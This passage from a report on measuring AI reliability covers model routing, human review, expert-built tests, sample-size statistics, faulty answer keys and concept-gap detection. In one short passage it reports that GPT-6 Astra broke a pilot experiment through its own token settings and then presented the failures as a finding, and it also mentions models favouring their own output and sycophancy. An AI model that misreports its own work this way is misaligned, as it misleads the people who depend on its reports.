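An organisation that can tolerate 3% errors would choose the medium threshold if it relied on the benchmark, but 9.5% of the answers it accepted would then be wrong. The high threshold would meet its target but leave 65% of the work to people. The organisation therefore needs a curve drawn from its own tasks, or a separate threshold for each type of task.

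### Choosing between models

If different models are good at different things, an organisation could send each question to the model most likely to get it right. This is called routing. These routers choose between models, whereas MIRROR's outside router decided whether a model should do the work or pass it on. To estimate how much routing could improve results, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks in *The Capability Frontier*, covering areas such as coding, reasoning and medicine.

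The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4% accuracy. A router that always chose the model most likely to answer each question correctly would average 88.8%, which would cut the average error rate by 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%. Fowler and colleagues report a 54% reduction because they average the reductions on the 16 benchmarks. Some of the largest reductions came on tests where the best single model already made few errors, such as one on which accuracy rose from 97.4% to 99.5%.

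The larger figure in the paper's title, 82%, comes from having all 21 models answer every question ten times and having a perfect, free judge pick a correct answer whenever there is one. This raises average accuracy to 95.2%, but in this simple form it costs about 55 times as much as using the best single model. With a perfect judge, lucky guesses can also count as successes. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, accuracy reached 100% with one answer from each model, but 21 random guesses at such a question would include the right answer 99.8% of the time.

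An organisation could not expect to achieve either figure. Perfect routing requires knowing each model's chance of success on a question before any of them has answered it, and perfect judging requires recognising the right answer, which is often as hard as finding it. Fowler and colleagues state that their frontier is not a deployment strategy, though elsewhere they describe the gains as achievable today with existing models.

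Real routers fall well short of choosing the best model for every question. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. Even the best methods scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below perfect choice, and the top five were within about half a point of one another on every benchmark. One of the simplest methods, which finds the most similar questions in its training data and chooses the model that did best on them, did about as well as any.

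The routers had mostly learned which models were good in general, not which would answer a particular question correctly. On one benchmark, the 14% of questions that few models could answer accounted for 65% of the gap between the routers' results and those from choosing the best model for every question. Training the routers on 13 times as many questions, and using larger and better-trained networks to read them, raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues suggest that routers may need to see part of each model's attempt before choosing.

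Results from *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covers 33 models and 21 datasets, suggest how much it could help to know which models are strongest in each domain. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) reports that, on average, the best single model on this benchmark scored 68.0 and the best router 71.9. Choosing the best model for each dataset, with hindsight, would have scored 73.1, and choosing perfectly for each question would have scored 91.6. If the datasets are a fair stand-in for domains, knowing the best model in each one adds about five points to the best single model's score, and the best router already gets nearly four of them. The 18 or so further points from choosing perfectly depend on differences between questions within a dataset.

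Some routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline in *LLMRouterBench*. An organisation should therefore compare any router with the best single model on its own tasks. It should also be wary of small leads. In a medical example from Fowler and colleagues, one model led another on genetics, by 97.0% to 92.0%, but trailed it on professional medicine, by 93.8% to 95.2%. The first model also led on anatomy, by 85.2% to 84.4%, but that test has 135 questions, so the lead is a single question.

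### Supplying documents and paying for review

Retrieval can improve a model in its weak domains, as an alternative to steering work in those domains away from the model. In the example, suppose giving the model the right documents cuts its error rate on specialised tasks from 30% to 10%. The error rate in the workplace would fall by 14 points, from 21.6% to 7.6%, but the error rate on the benchmark would fall by only 4 points. A developer guided by the benchmark would undervalue this improvement, which is one reason Gans wants organisations to study their own workflow before deciding what to fix.

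Retrieval needs a collection of documents that covers the weak domain and a search that finds the right ones. Gans points out that a failed search can be useful too, because a system that finds no support for an answer can pass the question to a person. But documents don't help when the model uses them poorly. In the brand task, for example, the consultants already had the interview notes with the crucial details.

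Human review makes sense when the errors it prevents cost more than the checking. For each answer,

value of a check = error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error

If reviewers catch 80% of errors, checking a specialised answer in the example is worthwhile if an error costs more than about four times as much as a check. For a routine answer, the threshold is about 62 times. Reviewing only the 70 specialised answers in every 100 tasks would reduce the expected number of errors from 21.6 to 4.8. Reviewing the 30 routine answers as well would prevent only about half an error more.

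Gans argues that review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough to trust. This is true if the organisation is free to stop using the system. If the system were much worse, the organisation would do better to stop using it, and if it were much better, reviewers would have few errors to find.

The hardest number to estimate is the share of errors that reviewers catch. The consultants' experiment suggests this share could be low when wrong answers are well argued. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments as evidence that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, though most of those experiments used older and simpler systems.

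Reviewers may also lose skills that they no longer practise. In one study that Margondai and colleagues describe, experienced endoscopists began using AI to help find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, so the drop may not be due to a loss of skill.

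### Whether rapid progress makes the map obsolete

Models improve so quickly that a careful assessment of their weaknesses could be out of date within months. Margondai and colleagues found that models have repeatedly gone from performing well below experts to matching or beating them within one or two years. When researchers released the science test GPQA in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. About a year later, leading models had overtaken the experts.

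Benchmark progress doesn't translate directly into dependable work. A widely used measure of progress is the length of task a model can complete half the time. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the same model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks about a quarter as long. A model that completes two-hour tasks half the time would therefore reach 80% only on tasks of about half an hour, and many employers need far more than 80%.

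The errors a model makes before its replacement arrives also matter. Suppose the workplace in the example handles 1,000 tasks a month. The model would get about 210 of the 700 specialised tasks wrong, while people with a 5% error rate would get 35 wrong. Giving those tasks to people would prevent about 1,050 errors in six months, but it would take staff time. If errors are expensive, the map can be worth making even if the next model makes it obsolete.

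Much of the work also remains useful when a new model comes out. The organisation still knows its own mix of tasks and can reuse its test questions, provided they haven't leaked into the new model's training data. It needs to retest even if it expects an improvement, because an update can make a model worse in some domains, as happened with Olmo 3's factual scores.

Retesting also prevents what Gans calls an abstention trap, in which people who use a model only where they know it is safe may never discover that a later version has become good at something else. An organisation can regularly try new versions on a sample of the tasks it has ruled out and have a person check the results.

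*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies track reliability in each domain, classify uses by sector and by how easily an error can be reversed, and review the arrangements every three or six months. Nobody has tested the framework in practice, but reversibility is a sensible guide to how much testing a use needs. A clumsy draft of an internal memo takes a few minutes to fix, so staff can try the latest model without much testing. But wrongly refusing someone a disability benefit can leave them without money for months, and switching to a better model later won't undo that harm, so this use needs more testing beforehand.

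## Testing models on specialist work with few experts and few questions

Someone who knows the work has to supply an error rate for each type of task, and many specialist fields have few such people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, avoided this shortage by testing models on its own work, for which it already employed experts. In November 2026 it found that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of employees on any task (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

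### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch had run an earlier round in October with slightly older models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

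Graders marked the models' results by hand against a rubric, a list of the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

In November, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on tasks from Epoch's actual work, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, November 2026). Anyone using the index to choose between them would have missed the 17-point gap.

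With so few tasks, the gap is less certain than it looks. Suppose there were again 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The average difference would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Its 95% margin of error would be about 17 points, so a gap of that size would be barely distinguishable from no gap.

A model can also average 82% of requirements met without fully completing any task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 65% per requirement, it will do so about 1% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models mostly meet the easier ones.

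The faults are more informative than the averages. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphics, produced a chart too crowded to read easily, whereas a staff designer had made a simple one. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would make poor substitutes for the human graders.

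Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Before publishing the October results, Epoch dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing tasks once a model can do them tends to leave only tasks that no model can do, so "none met the standard" describes only the part of Epoch's work that remained in the test.

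Thin data coverage probably doesn't explain the crowded chart, since the model was given the relevant examples. Coverage may matter more in research design. Published papers describe many finished experiments but few of the abandoned versions or the reasons for abandoning them, so a model may have seen little of the judgment involved. Epoch's test can't separate this explanation from Karpathy's, which is that training rewards what a program can check.

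### Faults that are hard to describe

Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, came to a similar view much less formally, by trying Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he writes that the model's unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations", which makes it harder to describe.

In one challenge, Mollick asked Fable to recreate a literature course that W. H. Auden taught at the University of Michigan in 1941, which had 6,000 pages of reading, and to make it enjoyable. Fable researched the course, wrote a piece on each of 35 major works and built a website. Mollick found no major errors, and he thinks the job would have taken people months. But the first version was an accurate, dreary fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. When he asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered,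 Fable wrote confident readings without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each fault in minutes, but didn't notice any of them until it was told.

Mollick isn't sure whether this is a weakness of the model, a difference in taste or his own failure to say what he wanted. A tester has to decide which it is before writing a rubric, and two experts might disagree.

His account is one expert user's impression of a few projects, and his remark about hallucinations is too broad. Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the questions incorrectly in AA-Omniscience, where it couldn't search. The remark is more accurate when a model can look things up and check its work, as Fable did with Auden's writings.

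A simple test also misses omissions. In Surge AI's tax benchmark, *DAYJOB* (2026), a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. To exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would work, but didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters a great deal if the sale is delayed. A program that compared the agent's conclusion with a reference answer would mark it correct, and only someone who knows what a tax adviser should volunteer would put the deadline in the rubric.

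### What twenty questions can show

Suppose an expert in irrigation law has time to write 20 questions, and a model gets 14 right. Its score is 70%, but its true accuracy, meaning its accuracy over all the questions the expert might have written, could be quite different. A standard method, the Wilson interval, keeps every true accuracy *p* for which the observed score *s* on *n* questions would be unsurprising:

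|*s* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For *s* = 0.7 and *n* = 20, this holds for any *p* from 48% to 85%, so the model might be wrong half the time or one time in seven. With the same score on 100 questions, the range would be 60% to 78%, and on 500, 66% to 74%. Halving the width of the range takes about four times as many questions.

Even a perfect score on 20 questions leaves doubt, because a model with a true error rate of 14% would get all 20 right about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, a model would have to answer 299 questions without a mistake.

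Comparing two models on the same questions helps, because both get the same mix of easy and hard ones, but 20 questions are still too few. Suppose one model gets 14 right and a second gets the same 14 plus three more. The models differ on only three questions, and if they were equally good, all three differences would favor the same model a quarter of the time. Even with every difference favoring the same model, there would have to be six before chance became an unlikely explanation by the usual 5% standard.

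These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of the domain. If an expert writes all 20 from cases in one office, the calculations apply only to that office's cases.

Small tests in low-resource languages show how noisy scores can be. In *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions*, Sedova, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English mixed with a little text in another language, and tested saved versions, called checkpoints, during training. On a test of everyday physical reasoning with 100 questions per language, scores moved between consecutive checkpoints by up to 16 points in Igbo (at least 16 changed answers), 10 in Yoruba and 6 in Amharic. On German tests, they moved by about one point.

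Noise this large can hide the effect researchers are looking for. Sedova and colleagues tested an inexpensive remedy for scarce data, which replaces words in the English training text with dictionary translations. On the Yoruba questions, their smaller model scored 47% without the method and 55% with its main version, while their larger model scored 55% and 57%. Both gains are smaller than the largest swing between neighbouring checkpoints. The team's evidence is much stronger in German, French and Chinese, where they had better tests.

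Averaging several checkpoints would smooth out the swings. It wouldn't make the 100 questions any more representative of Yoruba.

### When the answer key is wrong

A test needs correct reference answers, and in a specialist field few people can check them. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, has 2,500 difficult questions that specialists wrote in more than a hundred subjects. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, audited the chemistry and biology answers. It used an AI agent to compare them with the scientific literature and had human experts review a sample. It estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of this element, and it may be neither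 a gas nor chemically inert.

Part of the cause is that the makers kept questions that leading models got wrong, and a question with a wrong answer key almost always passes that filter. Suppose specialists submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the 95 sound ones. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

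A faulty answer key can also make a model look weak in a domain where it isn't. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in both mathematics and chemistry, but the key is wrong on 3% of the mathematics questions and 29% of the chemistry questions. If the model never repeats the key's mistakes, it will score 78% in mathematics and 57% in chemistry. Someone studying data coverage could easily spend months trying to explain this 21-point gap, which comes entirely from errors in the key.

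The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its composite index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests. In October 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on the refined set. Cleaner answers make the overall score more trustworthy, but if the 1,000 questions still covered a hundred subjects, there would be only about ten for each, which could make performance in a single subject harder to measure than with the original exam.

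Other benchmarks have similar problems. In October, Mantell and Stewart listed eight of Epoch AI's recent benchmark reviews. Epoch AI had verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little public information to judge the other four.

### Domains that an average hides

Even a large test with a perfect answer key may contain hardly any questions on a particular domain. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 questions, ten of them on irrigation law. A model that is right 90% of the time in every domain will score about 90%. A model that gets every irrigation question wrong and 90% of the rest right will score 89.1%. The margin of error is about two points, so readers can't tell from the overall score that the second model is useless on irrigation law. Gans's comparison of benchmark and workplace implies that a firm practising mostly irrigation law would find out quickly.

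Averages can also hide large differences within well-tested subjects. On MATH, a set of contest problems, one team found an overall score of 54%, but scores by topic ranged from 27% to 74%. Rankings can also differ by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee found that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

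Reporting each domain separately reveals such reversals only if the test has enough questions in each domain. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 domains, including chip design, law and materials science (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). That is about 19 tasks per domain, so the pass rate in any one domain would be roughly as uncertain as the 14 out of 20 above. GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx overall, although it trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's tasks. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests cover different work.

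Kan and colleagues chose domains where they expect frontier models to have the most impact, and deliberately left out fields such as government and real estate. That is reasonable for tracking frontier models, but laboratories also favour valuable work in training, so a domain that few customers pay for can end up with both little training data and few test questions.

### Looking for gaps inside the model

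*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to find such blind spots automatically. Ferrando and colleagues used the same tool to find features for familiar names. Another model gives each of the autoencoder's thousands of features a short label, such as "English Premier League football discussions". Bohacek and colleagues treat these features as a list of concepts, run every benchmark question through the model being tested, and record how strongly each concept is active, averaged over the question's tokens.

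Two calculations follow. The first measures how well a benchmark covers a concept:

concept coverage = total activation of the concept / average total activation of all concepts

A value of 1 is average for that benchmark, and a value near zero means that the benchmark practically never touches the concept. The second calculation measures how well the model does when the concept is active:

concept score = Σ(activation × result) / Σ activation

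The result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with fractions for partial credit. Suppose "easements" is active in three questions, at strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model gets only the first wrong. Its score for easements is (0.3 + 0.1)/1.0 = 0.4, although it got two of the three questions right, because it missed the question most concerned with easements. Both measures are then averaged over a suite of benchmarks, with each benchmark counting equally.

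Bohacek and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B on ten common benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. A few concepts dominated, and Premier League football was among the ten best covered, though a general test has no obvious reason to emphasize it. The ten benchmarks together missed 314 concepts, about 1% of the total, including some legal ones and many about an assistant's own instructions and limits.

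A benchmark doesn't have to cover every concept. A mathematics test, for example, can leave out contract law. A language model judged between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts to be relevant, depending on the benchmark, but someone still has to decide what each test should cover.

Without being set up to look for them, the method found weaknesses that other researchers had already documented, such as *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. This is good evidence that the method can detect real gaps, but weaker evidence that the new gaps it reports are real, because a method that flagged far too many concepts would also catch the known ones. Researchers can check a new gap directly by writing new questions on the flagged concept and seeing whether the model fails them.

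The method's most serious limit for thinly covered domains, which Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge, is that it can detect only concepts that the autoencoder represents. A model trained on almost no text about irrigation law may have no feature for it, in which case the domain would be missing from both the list of concepts and the test. The method is therefore better at finding neglected parts of what a model has learned than subjects it never learned.

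Small samples also make concept scores less reliable. The three weighted questions in the easement example provide about as much information as two equally weighted ones. And a model may score badly on a concept only because that concept tends to appear in questions that are hard for other reasons.

The method adds little computation to running the benchmarks, but it needs access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. They can use an open model's autoencoder instead, and coverage measured with one from Gemma 2 had a similar overall distribution to coverage measured with Llama's. However, the borrowed list has the open model's blind spots. All five models in the study were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For now, a sensible use of the method is to help choose what experts should write questions about next.

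### Making the most of a few experts

Generating questions from authoritative sources, as the agent behind AA-Omniscience does, needs the least expert time and can produce thousands of questions. This method misses what practitioners know but don't write down, and questions with short, exact answers can't test whether an adviser would have mentioned Anna's deadline. The sources are also likely to be in the training data, so a test built from them may cover the part of a domain that models know best and overstate how well the training data cover the whole domain. Experts still need to check a sample, since an agent can misread a statute and put the mistake in the answer key.

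Private tasks from practitioners are closer to the work. SemiAnalysis got its 206 tasks from 14 specialist partners, and Surge's tax benchmark has 50 simulated cases with 1,789 files, some of them contradictory. Developers can't train on tasks that stay private, but outsiders can't audit them either. FutureHouse could find the errors in Humanity's Last Exam only because the exam's questions were public. Practitioners may also put their own firm's habits into the rubric. Surge sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more of it.

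Another approach is to have a professional do the same job and ask a judge which result is better, ideally without saying who did which. This needs no answer key, and a judge can often recognise good work without being able to list its requirements in advance. The Remote Labor Index compares the work of AI agents with that of paid freelancers. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in all, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Its main measure is the share of projects on which human evaluators rate the agent's work at least as highly as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. That is about 38 projects, and the 95% range for the rate is roughly 12% to 21%.

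A pass-or-fail measure like this gives no credit for work that is nearly good enough, so the same work could score 82% on a rubric and zero here. The result also depends on which professional the model is compared with, because a careless freelancer is easy to match. Hiding who did the work doesn't help a judge who doesn't know the right answer, like the graders in the consultants' experiment. The judge has to be an expert with time to check the work, and a sparse domain lacks such experts.

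Pooling gets more out of the questions that already exist, by borrowing evidence from related domains. Suppose a model averages 85% across many areas of law, each with 20 questions, and scores 70% in irrigation law. The low score could be bad luck. A pooled estimate is

estimate = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × group average

where *w* = *V*/(*V* + *E*). *V* is the variance of true accuracy between the areas, and *E* is the variance that chance adds to a score on 20 questions. At 85% accuracy, chance gives a standard deviation of 8 points. If true accuracy also varies between areas with a standard deviation of 8 points, *w* is one half and the estimate for irrigation law is 77.5%. Its standard error falls from 8 points to under 6, which is worth about as much as doubling the number of questions.

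Pooling pulls an exceptional domain's estimated score towards those of related domains. If the model had scored 40% in irrigation law, the same formula would put it at 62.5%, making a severe weakness look mild. It is also hard to know which domains are related. Grouping Gleam with the established programming languages it resembles would have hidden how badly models did in it, and grouping human languages by their share of the web would have given a misleading estimate for Maltese. A tester can guard against this by writing more questions in any domain that scores far below its group, instead of relying on the pooled estimate.
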